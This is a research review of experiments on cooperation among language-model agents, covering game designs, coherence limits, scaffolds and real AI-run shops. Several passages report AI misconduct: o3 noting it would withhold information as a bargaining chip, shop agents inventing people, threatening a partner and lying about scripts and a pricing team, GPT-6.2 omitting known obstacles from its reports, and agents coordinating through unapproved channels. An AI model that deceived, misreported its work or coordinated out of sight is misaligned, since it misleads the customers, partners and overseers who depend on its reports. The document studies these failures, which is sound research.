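Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, the least cooperative model was GPT-4o at 42.9%, so Gemini 2.0 Flash must have cooperated at least that often. This difference of at least 34.6 points for a single model is not much smaller than the 48 points between Google's oldest and newest Flash models. De Melo and colleagues used one game instead of ten, and half of the models' partners were generous. The models also cooperated more with partners described as cooperative (58.5%) than with those described as competitive (33.4%).

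The number of rounds can matter even more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four dilemmas played only once, and all six defected throughout. The Claude models in Affonso's ten-round games mostly opened with cooperation, and Opus 4.6 did so every time. A partner's ability to retaliate later could account for much of that difference. *CoopEval* also tested changes to the rules, and cooperation returned most reliably when players could sign contracts that attached payments to their actions, or hand the decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. Repeating the game was much less effective when partners kept changing.

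These differences limit what readers can infer from two papers that test different model generations with different designs. An apparent rise in cooperation may come from gentler partners or a longer game. Researchers can attribute a change to the models only if they hold the design fixed, as de Melo and colleagues do.

### Unwilling or unable

Incompetence can also cause a low cooperation rate. Yadav and colleagues designed their information-sharing experiment to distinguish incompetence from unwillingness to cooperate, and made it as easy as possible for the agents. There are 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with its own set. Each task requires four pieces, a public directory shows who holds each one, and agents keep the pieces they share. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits every finished task completes about 204 tasks in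 20 rounds.

Three of the eight models show what automating one side of the exchange can reveal. As with GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash earlier, poor output with automated requests points to unwillingness, and poor output with automated replies points to inability. The figures are shares of the program's output:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
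| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 seems unwilling to share information, because it did nearly everything right once it no longer had to share. The agents also wrote private notes each round, and in 39% of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the task has no market. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote nothing of this kind in its notes.

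The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is weaker. Only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding. An agent that merely withheld information should do no worse when software writes the requests, yet o3-mini's output fell by two thirds. It still answered 77% of requests, down from 95%, but submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece, also down from 95%. The automatic requests may have distracted it from its own work. Similarly, when requests were automated, GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of them (65% instead of 45%) but completed half as many tasks. Overload can therefore look like unwillingness under this method, although o3's notes and output are consistent with each other.

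Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. The correlation between the models' scores on a general ranking and their output was only 0.16. With only eight models, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The more capable o3 did worse than o3-mini, but this one comparison cannot show how common such reversals are. All eight models date from 2025, and the experiment did not test whether their successors still bargain over free information.

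The researchers also ran the task for 10 and 30 rounds. The models' ranking changed little, except for GPT-5-mini. It reached 66% of the program's output in ten rounds, level with Claude Sonnet 4, but only 39% in thirty, when Sonnet 4 reached 61%. o3 rose from 15% in ten rounds to 25% in thirty. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5-mini became less willing to cooperate or lost track of a growing message history, but the ten-round version alone would have placed it among the better cooperators. Group size also mattered, since twenty DeepSeek-R1 agents together completed about 82 tasks, no more than ten agents did.

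### Strategies written before the game

Researchers can rule out forgetting by having a model write its strategy in advance and letting a program play it. Willis et al. (2025) did this with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated their experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of prompt. The same model turned them into code, and the programs played the prisoner's dilemma in matches of 1,000 rounds. The earnings then fed a simulation of evolution. In a population of 12 players, the more successful types multiplied at the expense of the others until only one type was left. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this 500 times for each condition and tested four predictions:

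| Prediction about the newer models | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategies still tend to take over | Held for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt |
| Aggressive strategies become more effective | Partly held |
| Results differ between developers | Held |
| Cooperation survives random errors better | Not confirmed |

In the two exceptions to the first prediction, neutral strategies won narrowly. The Claude results barely changed between generations. With the standard prompt, cooperative strategies took over in 49% of runs for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.6, and aggressive strategies took over in 4% and 2% of runs, respectively.

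Whether the second prediction held depended on the prompt. When the models criticized and rewrote their own strategies, the aggressive strategies earned more relative to the cooperative ones in all four cases. For Sonnet 4.6, their relative earnings rose from 61% to 91%. Without that step, the newer models' aggressive strategies showed no general gain.

Models differed more clearly by developer. Aggressive players took over in up to 77% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 66% with GPT-5.4 Mini when they began as the majority and moves sometimes went wrong. But Google's two models also differed a good deal from each other, and each model's coding skill affected its results, so the developer's training may not be the cause of the gap.

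The fourth prediction is directly relevant to mistakes in long runs. Random errors that reversed 10% of moves cut cooperative victories by about 6 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for its predecessor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For OpenAI's models, the loss grew from 6 points with ChatGPT-4o to 15 with GPT-5.4 Mini, but this again compares a larger model with a small one.

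Zúñiga Bolívar's stable results are compatible with Affonso's unstable ones because they measure different things. The models wrote cooperative and aggressive strategies because the prompt asked for both, so the outcome shows which kind succeeds but is little evidence of which kind a model would choose for itself. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated and earned about one point a round, while two cooperative strategies each earned three. Cooperation won easily because the aggressive strategies were so crude. If a later model wrote subtler ones, it would look less cooperative in this experiment even if its own willingness to cooperate had not changed.

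*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when their instructions favor individual gain. The models wrote strategies in advance, which were then used in groups of up to 256 players. The six models came from six different developers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a model's age from that of its developer. The older Mistral 7B also wrote nearly the same strategies whether the prompt asked it to exploit others or to help the group. Groups using the strategies it wrote when asked to exploit others did well in part because it had failed to follow that instruction.

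Some failures in that experiment had nothing to do with selfishness. In one game, at least half of the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and large groups of GPT-5 Mini strategies did very badly. Some strategies assumed a rota, in which even-numbered players contribute in even-numbered rounds, and punished players who broke it. The players had no way to agree on a rota, and the prompt had ruled it out.

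### GovSim since 2024

GovSim, the fishing game from the broken-quota example, shows more clearly how a failure of ability can fade. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss what to do next. In the version that *Theory of Scene* describes, the resource collapses if it falls below 5 of its 100 units. When Piatti and colleagues introduced the game in 2024, along with versions about a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute, few models could prevent a collapse. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much.

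By 2025, two of OpenAI's small models had solved this version of the problem. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) ran GovSim with four agents. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, the resource lasted all 12 rounds in every run, and no agent took more than the sustainable amount. Each agent took an average of 10 units a round, when it could have sustainably taken 12.5. Llama 3.1 405B succeeded in 80% of runs, Mistral Large in a third and Llama 3.3 70B in a fifth. With Mistral 7B, the resource collapsed after about one round. Only the two OpenAI models achieved the perfect stability that the abstract reports for cooperative agents in general.

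The agents could manage the lake when all of them cooperated, but they could seldom protect it from a member that overfished. When the researchers made one of the four agents uncooperative, the resource survived in only 20% of runs with GPT-5-mini and in none with GPT-4.1-mini.

GPT-5-mini's cooperation varied widely across these studies. It managed GovSim perfectly, withheld free information from its teammates, and cooperated only 6% of the time in Affonso's games, where it was labeled an "unconditional defector". One possible explanation is that the incentives differ. In GovSim, an agent that empties the lake loses its own future catch, so restraint can benefit even a selfish agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection gives the higher payoff in any single round. The conversation between rounds may also help GovSim agents coordinate.

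No one seems to have published a rerun of the original game with the leading models of 2026. Recent studies have changed the game to suit other questions. *Theory of Scene* removes the conversation, and *Social Priors* (2026) uses specially trained versions of a model with its built-in reasoning switched off. Neither can show how much the leading models have improved since 2024.

### Change without a clear direction

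Differences between successive releases are not shrinking among the large models that Affonso tested, as they should be if dispositions were settling. GPT-5.4 cooperated 25 points more than GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Claude models come closest to stable dispositions, but the evidence for the larger ones covers only the step from 4.5 to 4.6, and Sonnet's last-round behavior changed even then. Later Claude models changed more visibly in the Arena, where Opus 5 took part in price agreements in every game and Opus 5.5 rejected them all.

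Cooperation also does not improve steadily. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, while OpenAI's small models became less so. Affonso attributes the differences to each developer's training methods. This is plausible, since developers revise their methods between releases and may not be trying to keep cooperation constant, but the data are not enough to identify the effect of each change. Results from the harmony game suggest that the models' understanding of the games has improved more consistently than their cooperation.

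The evidence therefore best supports the view that dispositions merely change. It doesn't cover the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models, which could still be steadier. But waiting for them would not by itself make a cooperation rate last, though findings about rules such as contracts may prove more durable. Measuring the rates again is at least cheap. Affonso's entire study cost $1,950, and the 449 trials of Opus 4.6 cost about $70, less than a tenth of what one year of Vending-Bench 2 costs with GPT-6 Astra.

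## Designing experiments around the limits

Ten-round games already work around coherence limits because they give an agent little to forget. Researchers who need more rounds can keep agents coherent in other ways, but each method changes the society they are studying. Agents that stay coherent longer on their own need less of this help.

### Choosing the length of a run

Suppose a researcher has ten agents with a per-round reliability of p = 0.9999 and wants all ten to stay coherent in 95% of runs. The chance that they do is p^(NT), so the longest suitable run is

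T = ln 0.95 / (10 × ln 0.9999) ≈ 51 rounds

The same agents have an even chance of lasting 693 rounds, so the stricter standard costs more than nine tenths of the length.

The researcher can estimate p from pilot runs. For each agent, they count the rounds until its first fatal slip, or until the run ends if it never slips. The number of slips divided by the total number of rounds counted is the estimated slip rate, 1 − p. Twenty pilot runs of 50 rounds with ten agents give about 10,000 agent-rounds. If four agents slip, the estimated rate is 0.0004, and the longest run at the 95% standard is about 13 rounds. But four slips are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for that length is 5 to 47 rounds.

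Showing that p is at least 0.9999 takes about 30,000 agent-rounds without a slip, or 59 full runs of 51 rounds. But if all 59 runs are clean, they also show directly, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of such runs stay coherent, regardless of how slips are distributed within a run. The formula therefore saves work only when the researcher plans a longer run or a larger group than the pilot had, and its answer then depends heavily on the assumption that slips are independent and equally likely in every round.

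Pilot data can show when that assumption is wrong. If slips were independent, the chance that all four would fall in the same one of the twenty runs would be 1 in 8,000. Such a cluster would suggest a shared cause, such as an error in a summary that all ten agents read. Shared causes make the 51-round limit too cautious. If the slip rate rises during a run, the limit is too high, because a short pilot underestimates the rate in longer runs.

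### Measuring when behavior changes

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can show whether the rate changes. A survival curve plots the share of agents that have not yet experienced some event, such as a first memory error, at each point in a run. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t)

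where n is the number of agents still being followed at a step and d is the number that experience the event at that step. If 6 of 100 agents slip at step 1 and 2 of the remaining 94 at step 2, the curve falls to 94% and then to 92%. An agent whose run ends early because the money ran out counts until that point and then leaves n without counting as a failure. With a constant slip rate, the curve is p^t, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so any bend means that the rate across the group is changing.

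*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, ICLR 2026) applied this method to 84,540 runs with eight models. The task imitated the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one point and end the run, or wait. An agent that waited through all 20 steps received two points. The researchers varied whether agents saw what others chose, whether they had to question themselves before acting, and their persona, such as a child or someone who craves marshmallows.

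About 17% of the agents took the early reward. If the rate had been constant, it would have been just under 1% per step, but 6.2% of the agents took the reward at the first step. The timing also differed between models. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly constant rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took the reward mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had one peak early and another late. A single value of p would describe Haiku reasonably well, but it would mislead a researcher planning a run with Llama.

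The combined curve for all the agents is less informative about any single agent. At any given step, the odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for agents with a child persona as for agents with an adult persona. Impatient agents therefore left early, and the rate of giving in among the rest would have fallen even if no agent had become more patient. Zhao found the same ambiguity in METR's data.

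The numbers also don't measure coherence. An agent that plays a child and eats the marshmallow is arguably staying in character, and only 1.6% of the explanations that agents gave before taking the reward showed confusion about the rules. The agents' reasons changed over time. Early on, 43% cited craving, while late in the run 42% cited costs and benefits and 20% cited fatigue. Language models do not tire of waiting, and Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably imitating how people talk about self-control. If a researcher sorts defections in round 400 by the agents' stated reasons, those reasons could be imitation too.

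The method still suits cooperation experiments. Researchers could draw one curve showing when agents first fail a memory question and another showing when they first break an agreement. If agreements start to break while nearly all the agents still answer the memory questions correctly, forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause. Asking an agent about its quota reminds it of the quota, so researchers should question a copy of the agent that takes no further part in the run.

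### What each workaround changes

The simplest workaround is to shorten the run. The agents can then keep the whole history in view, so researchers don't have to decide what they should remember. But slow processes such as reputation have less time to develop, and a known last round, which changes how some models play, comes sooner. Liu and colleagues avoided a known last round by telling agents that another round would follow with, for instance, a 99% chance, which gives an average run of about 100 rounds. Keeping 95% of runs within 51 rounds would require a chance of about 94%, which shortens the average run to about 17 rounds.

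A researcher can also restart agents from a written state. Anthropic distinguishes such a reset, in which a fresh agent takes over with a handoff document, from compaction, in which the same agent continues with a summary of its history. After a reset, the new agent depends on what the document contains, so a society of agents would lose any grudges, apologies and half-finished negotiations that were not written down. If the agents write their own handoffs, they may leave out promises that work against their interests.

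The content of the written state can determine the result. When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation, without changing its length, cooperation recovered substantially. A handoff that lists only the agreements in force may have a similar effect, because it omits the times someone broke them.

Written states also allow an unusually clean experiment. A researcher could save the fishery just before round 400, restart it a hundred times, and remind the agents of the quota in half of the copies, which nobody can do with a group of people. The experiment requires a complete record, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one way to keep it, by logging every event outside the model's context window. Software can then return to any earlier point, even if the agent's own summary omits it.

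External memory and reminders let the run continue without interruption. If the scaffold shows the quota and the correct stock every round, an agent that overfishes has probably chosen to. But in a human group, cooperation includes keeping track of who promised what, reminding others and arguing about what was agreed. A perfect public ledger does all of this for the agents. It also lets them see everyone's complete reputation without any work, so researchers can't use these agents to study gossip or the effort of monitoring.

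Letting agents keep their own notes preserves more of this, but the results then depend on how well each model takes notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, mostly recording what characters had said, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten organized files, including one of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. In a cooperation experiment, researchers could easily mistake such a difference for a difference in willingness to keep promises.

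Scripted partners reduce the number of agents that have to stay coherent. With one model agent among nine scripts, the 95% standard allows 513 rounds instead of 51. The researcher can also make a script defect at a chosen moment, and so knows what the agent is responding to. But scripts can't negotiate a new rule or be persuaded, and they respond to the agent only in ways the researcher wrote in advance. Automating one side of an exchange, as Yadav and colleagues did, keeps more of the interaction. Both designs are better for measuring one agent's disposition than for learning what a group would work out for itself.

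The last option is to admit only models that pass a coherence check, and then let them interact freely. The check has to be long enough, because a model with a p = 0.99 chance of staying coherent in each round would pass a 20-round check 82% of the time, but a group of ten such models would have only an even chance of all staying coherent for about seven rounds. Selection may also change the result. If the models that reason well enough to pass also defect more often in the final round, the admitted group will look less cooperative than models in general.

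Discarding runs after they have gone wrong can bias the results. Even if each agent has a 0.9999 chance of getting through a round without a slip, about a third of 400-round runs with ten agents would contain one. If conflict makes the history longer and more confusing, societies with more conflict will lose coherence more often, and removing them will make the agents look more peaceful than they are. Researchers should therefore report results with and without the discarded runs.

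### Groups that contain incoherent agents

Some group-level findings may not require every agent to stay coherent. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in a network. Each agent's prompt summarized the previous round, so the agents had little to remember. The researchers tried nine open models and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average results came closest to the human data.

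As with people, cooperation among the agents fell in the early rounds and then settled, and it reached similar levels in a regular grid and in a network where some players had many more neighbors than others. But the individual agents did not behave like people. In the grid, the average person cooperated 37% of the time and the average agent 29%, and the agents varied much less than people did (a standard deviation of 7 points, compared with 17). People tended to cooperate more when more of their neighbors had just cooperated, whereas agents in the grid that had just defected tended to cooperate less. The match in group behavior is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had picked the model for that match.

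The researchers then replaced 20% of the agents with programs that chose at random. The curve kept its general shape. It followed the ups and downs of the human data more closely in both fixed networks, but less closely when neighbors changed every round. The random programs are only a rough stand-in for incoherent agents, since they err independently and from the start, while a confused language model may repeat the same error for a hundred rounds.

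Averages over many agents and comparisons between two versions of a society are the findings most likely to hold up when some agents are incoherent. If a fifth of the members act at random in both versions and the others don't react to them, the difference in average cooperation shrinks by a fifth, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many runs. The comparison fails if one version also makes agents less coherent, for example because a new system of punishments lengthens every prompt. Findings that depend on particular members are much more fragile. One confused agent can empty a lake of fish or block a unanimous vote, and a study of reputation is worth little if agents misremember who cheated.

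The main objection to workarounds is that they can hide the process under study, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' results also bear on this. Their agents produced a familiar group pattern through different individual rules, and someone who saw only the cooperation rate would not have known. Agents with a perfect ledger might likewise keep their agreements as well as a human village does, without any of the habits that villagers rely on. People write contracts and appoint witnesses partly because memories fail, so agents that never need to remember anything may have no reason to invent such institutions.

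Workarounds produce results now and allow comparisons in which only one thing differs. This is enough for many questions about dispositions and the effects of given rules. For questions about how norms arise, researchers would do better to vary the workaround itself. Running the same society with and without a ledger, for example, would show how much of its cooperation depends on the ledger.

### How long a scaffold stays useful

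A workaround built into a scaffold takes effort, and a new model may make it unnecessary. Joel Becker of METR said on the podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that scaffolding is valuable within a model generation but "not so valuable" across generations. The hosts had just mentioned Noam Brown of OpenAI, who predicted in a 2025 episode, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that scaffolds would "eventually be washed away by scale". Brown still thought they were worth using in the short term. Both men were giving impressions in conversation, and neither cited a test.

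In a related comparison, METR (2026) found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did not have significantly longer time horizons with their makers' elaborate coding scaffolds than with METR's general ones. The result shows that more scaffolding isn't always better, but not what happens when a scaffold is used with a newer model.

Anthropic found one case that fits Becker's view. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early when its context window appeared nearly full, so an engineer added context resets. Opus 4.5 rarely did this, so the engineer removed the resets. Dividing the work into short stages also became unnecessary with Opus 4.6, although a separate planner and a separate evaluator still helped. But in another case, the newer models gained more from the same scaffold. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5's score on a web-search test stayed at 43% when it was given more room for compaction, while Opus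 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup.

The most direct test comes from Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *StarHarness* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). A coding agent repeatedly modified a scaffold for GPT-5.4 and kept the changes that raised its scores on office and computer-support tasks. The researchers then gave the finished scaffold to GPT-5.5 without further changes:

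| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, default scaffold | GPT-5.4, improved scaffold | GPT-5.5, default scaffold | GPT-5.5, improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 40.0% | 75.0% | 50.8% | 78.7% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 23.3% | 43.7% | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| AutomationBench | 57.1% | 83.2% | 59.6% | 84.9% |

The scaffold improved GPT-5.5's score less than GPT-5.4's on every benchmark, but GPT-5.5 also had less room to improve. On ITBench, the scaffold closed 58% of the gap to a perfect score for GPT-5.4 and 57% for GPT-5.5. On AutomationBench, it closed 61% and 63%. The scaffold clearly lost value only on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where the share of the gap it closed fell from 27% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 also used a higher reasoning setting there. On all three benchmarks, the older model with the improved scaffold beat the newer model without it. This contradicts a strong reading of Becker's remark, at least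 for a single step between generations.

Scaffolds carry over less predictably between unrelated models. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold built with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six of the other models tested. But *Reinforcement Building* (2026) reports that a scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 percentage points.

A scaffold's contents probably matter more than its age. Of the changes that Esakkiraja and colleagues kept, many repaired faulty tools or stated workplace rules missing from the tools' descriptions. A better model still needs that information, whereas Anthropic's resets compensated for a habit that later models lost. A ledger of promises and catches should therefore stay useful as long as the history doesn't fit in the context window, while instructions that stop a particular model from panicking may be obsolete within months.

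None of these tests measured cooperation. The scaffold can also confound comparisons between model generations. If researchers adapt it to each new model, a change in cooperation may come from the scaffold, but if they keep it fixed, it may suit one model better than another. Running each new model with both the old scaffold and an adapted one would separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, but it would take roughly twice as many runs.

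## Studying the limits as risks of deployed systems

The second response to coherence limits is to study the lapses they cause for their own sake. A researcher can discard a run in which an agent forgot its quota, but when a deployed agent forgets a customer's order, the customer is left without it. This response assumes only that agents in everyday use will keep working close to their coherence limits, whether or not those limits are permanent.

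### Why deployed agents may stay near their limits

Companies often have reason not to run the best model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, aiming Sol at everyday use and charging a quarter of Astra's price for it (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). But Sol nearly matched Astra on a coding benchmark, so choosing the cheaper model may now sacrifice little quality. Older models that remain in use, such as Mittal's example of GPT-4o-mini, are a bigger worry. Prices and launch dates are only indirect evidence of which models companies run, and a count of working hours by model would measure this directly.

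Deployed agents may also run for longer than agents in experiments, and next to agents that their operators don't control. Akkil and colleagues make this claim about customer-service fleets and infrastructure managers but give no usage figures. Their mixed town suggests that such agents can change how an agent next to them behaves. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), agents made contact through unapproved channels in many of the year's cybersecurity incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute saw instances of one model use public code repositories to coordinate and to interfere. These cases don't show how common such contact is.

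The last part of the argument is that people delegate longer work as agents improve. Suppose an agent makes a fatal slip once in 1,000 steps, and its user accepts a 10% chance that a task fails. By the formula for a single agent, the user can delegate tasks of about 105 steps. If the slip rate falls to one in 10,000 and the user still accepts a 10% chance of failure, the tasks grow to about 1,050 steps. The user sees a tenth as many failures for the same total amount of work, but each can come after ten times as many steps, in which the agent may have made ten times as many promises. The argument fails if users become less tolerant of failure or run out of longer tasks. Data on delegated tasks could settle whether it holds. It does if tasks get longer while their failure rate stays flat. If the failure rate falls, users are delegating shorter tasks than their earlier tolerance would allow.

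In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave an AI agent an office shop to run. Anthropic opened branches in New York and London while the agent still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Within a year the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). But the project exists partly to find out how agents fail, so its owners have a reason to push agents beyond what they can do reliably, and most businesses don't.

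The newest models still break down. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI thinks some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

### What went wrong in real shops

In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, at a loss. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the full history would not fit in its context window.

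Some of the failures Anthropic describes were bad judgment. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. Others look more like lost coherence. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In another case, an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten the decision or given in to the next customer who asked.

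The worst episode began when the agent invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, which did the shop's physical work. When a real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed the original contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. It returned to normal only after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Andon Labs had done nothing wrong, and a partner that took the threat seriously could reasonably have withdrawn.

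By the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, weeks with a loss had become rare. Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the older model, but much else had changed too:

| Change | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Newer models | No separate estimate |
| Mandatory checks of prices and delivery times | Among the most effective changes; prices rose and promised waits grew longer but more realistic |
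| A second agent as CEO | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| A separate agent for custom merchandise | Many of its products made a decent profit |
| Firmer prompts | Fewer unwise discounts |

The shop also gained tools for tracking customers, seeing what each item had cost and collecting payment before ordering. These changes overlapped, and staff grew tired of pressing the agent for deals, so the results can't show how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic compares the mandatory checks to institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. This supports the view that operators can fix part of the problem without waiting for a better model.

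Adding a supervisor, the CEO agent, helped less. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Many of the remaining failures were errors in judging whom to believe. In one case, which a perfect memory would not have prevented, the shopkeeper accepted an employee's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted to name the CEO "Big Dawg". It eventually announced that a staff member had won election as the actual CEO.

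Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven real vending machines, six language models and more than 500 users. The machines took in over $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. The report probably overlaps with Project Vend, so the two should not count as independent confirmations. Both describe a business called Vendings and Stuff and a CEO agent that talks about its "empire".

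Agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders. Andon Labs believes that most of these errors were unintentional, because the correct facts no longer fit in the context window or the agent forgot to check them with a tool. Other cases look more like deception. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a script that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when staff doubted this, it gave the script's name and listed its inputs. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, claimed that a pricing team set its prices. When a staff member asked who was on the team, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had no actual names, then gave four. That reasoning makes the second case clearer than the first, but a customer couldn't tell either from an honest mistake.

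An agent could also overreact when a partner did not respond. When Andon Labs' staff did not respond for a while to a refund problem, the CEO agent wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filled its records with useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs observed that such language seems to grow as agents exchange messages, and that in extreme cases they stop using their tools efficiently. But it saw no agent act on this rhetoric by seizing power.

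Customers at these AI companies tried to trick the agents, often several times a day at each site, so an ordinary shop would probably see fewer failures. The agents also ran on models from 2025, whose successors do far better in simulated vending. The two projects are therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail now.

### Obstacles that agents don't report

At least one weakness grew between recent releases. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the card's overview refers to "known obstacles", which makes forgetting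 an unlikely cause. An agent could still leave out an obstacle from a habit of writing tidy reports, without intending to mislead.

Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. But another company could use the same model without such instructions, and its partners might not know that the instructions were missing.

Such omissions matter because partners plan around what an agent reports. Suppose the ten fishing agents rely on one agent to count the stock, and the file with the latest count is missing. The agent reports last month's figure of 100 tons without mentioning the problem, but the lake now holds 60. The group has agreed to catch half the stock, so it catches 50 tons and leaves 10, which grow back to only 20. Had the agent reported the missing file, the others could have waited for a new count. With the right figure, they would have caught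 30 tons and the stock would have recovered to 60.

All ten agents kept to their quota, but the next count will make it look as if someone cheated. Reporting the missing file would also have given the other agents a reason not to retaliate. If the others believe it, an honest account of an obstacle could protect cooperation, as seeing a partner's intentions did in Rand and Fudenberg's experiment.

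### One missed commitment between two tit-for-tat players

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs between agents with the same goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion when agents cooperate but should be competing. Lapses in coherence can contribute to miscoordination and conflict. Hammond and colleagues point out that joint projects suffer whenever one party can't be trusted to do its part, whether because of its incentives or its incompetence.

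A simple game shows how a lapse can do lasting damage. Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each three points and mutual defection one. If only one defects, it earns five and the other gets nothing. Both play tit-for-tat. In round 2, agent A forgets a commitment:

| Round | A | B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
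| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

B punishes A in round 3, A retaliates in round 4, and they keep taking turns punishing each other indefinitely. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If A lapses again in round 5, both defect in that round and every later one, earning one point each per round.

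Now suppose that each player independently forgets to cooperate with probability 1 − p in any round in which it meant to, and never cooperates by accident. Its move in round t copies its partner's previous move, which copied its own move before that, and so on back to round 1. The move is therefore cooperative only if no lapse occurred anywhere in that chain:

P(cooperation in round t) = p^t

This matches the formula for a single agent that never recovers from a slip. Each lapse in this game lasts only one round, but retaliation makes its effect permanent. With p = 0.999, a player has a 67% chance of cooperating in round 400. With p = 0.9999, the chance is 96% in round 400 but falls to 67% by round 4,000. If owners respond to better agents by arranging dealings that last ten times as long, cooperation ends up no higher than before.

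Generosity largely solves this problem. If both players let one defection in ten pass, the long-run share of cooperative moves, x, satisfies

x = p × (x + 0.1 × (1 − x))

which gives 99% for p = 0.999. If only one player forgives, both still cooperate about 98% of the time. The policy is also hard to exploit, because a partner that always defected would average only about 1.4 points a round.

Contrition, the other remedy that Wu and Axelrod discuss, is less suitable for an agent that loses track of things. To accept a punishment, it must know that it did something wrong. An agent that has forgotten the agreement will see the punishment as an unprovoked attack.

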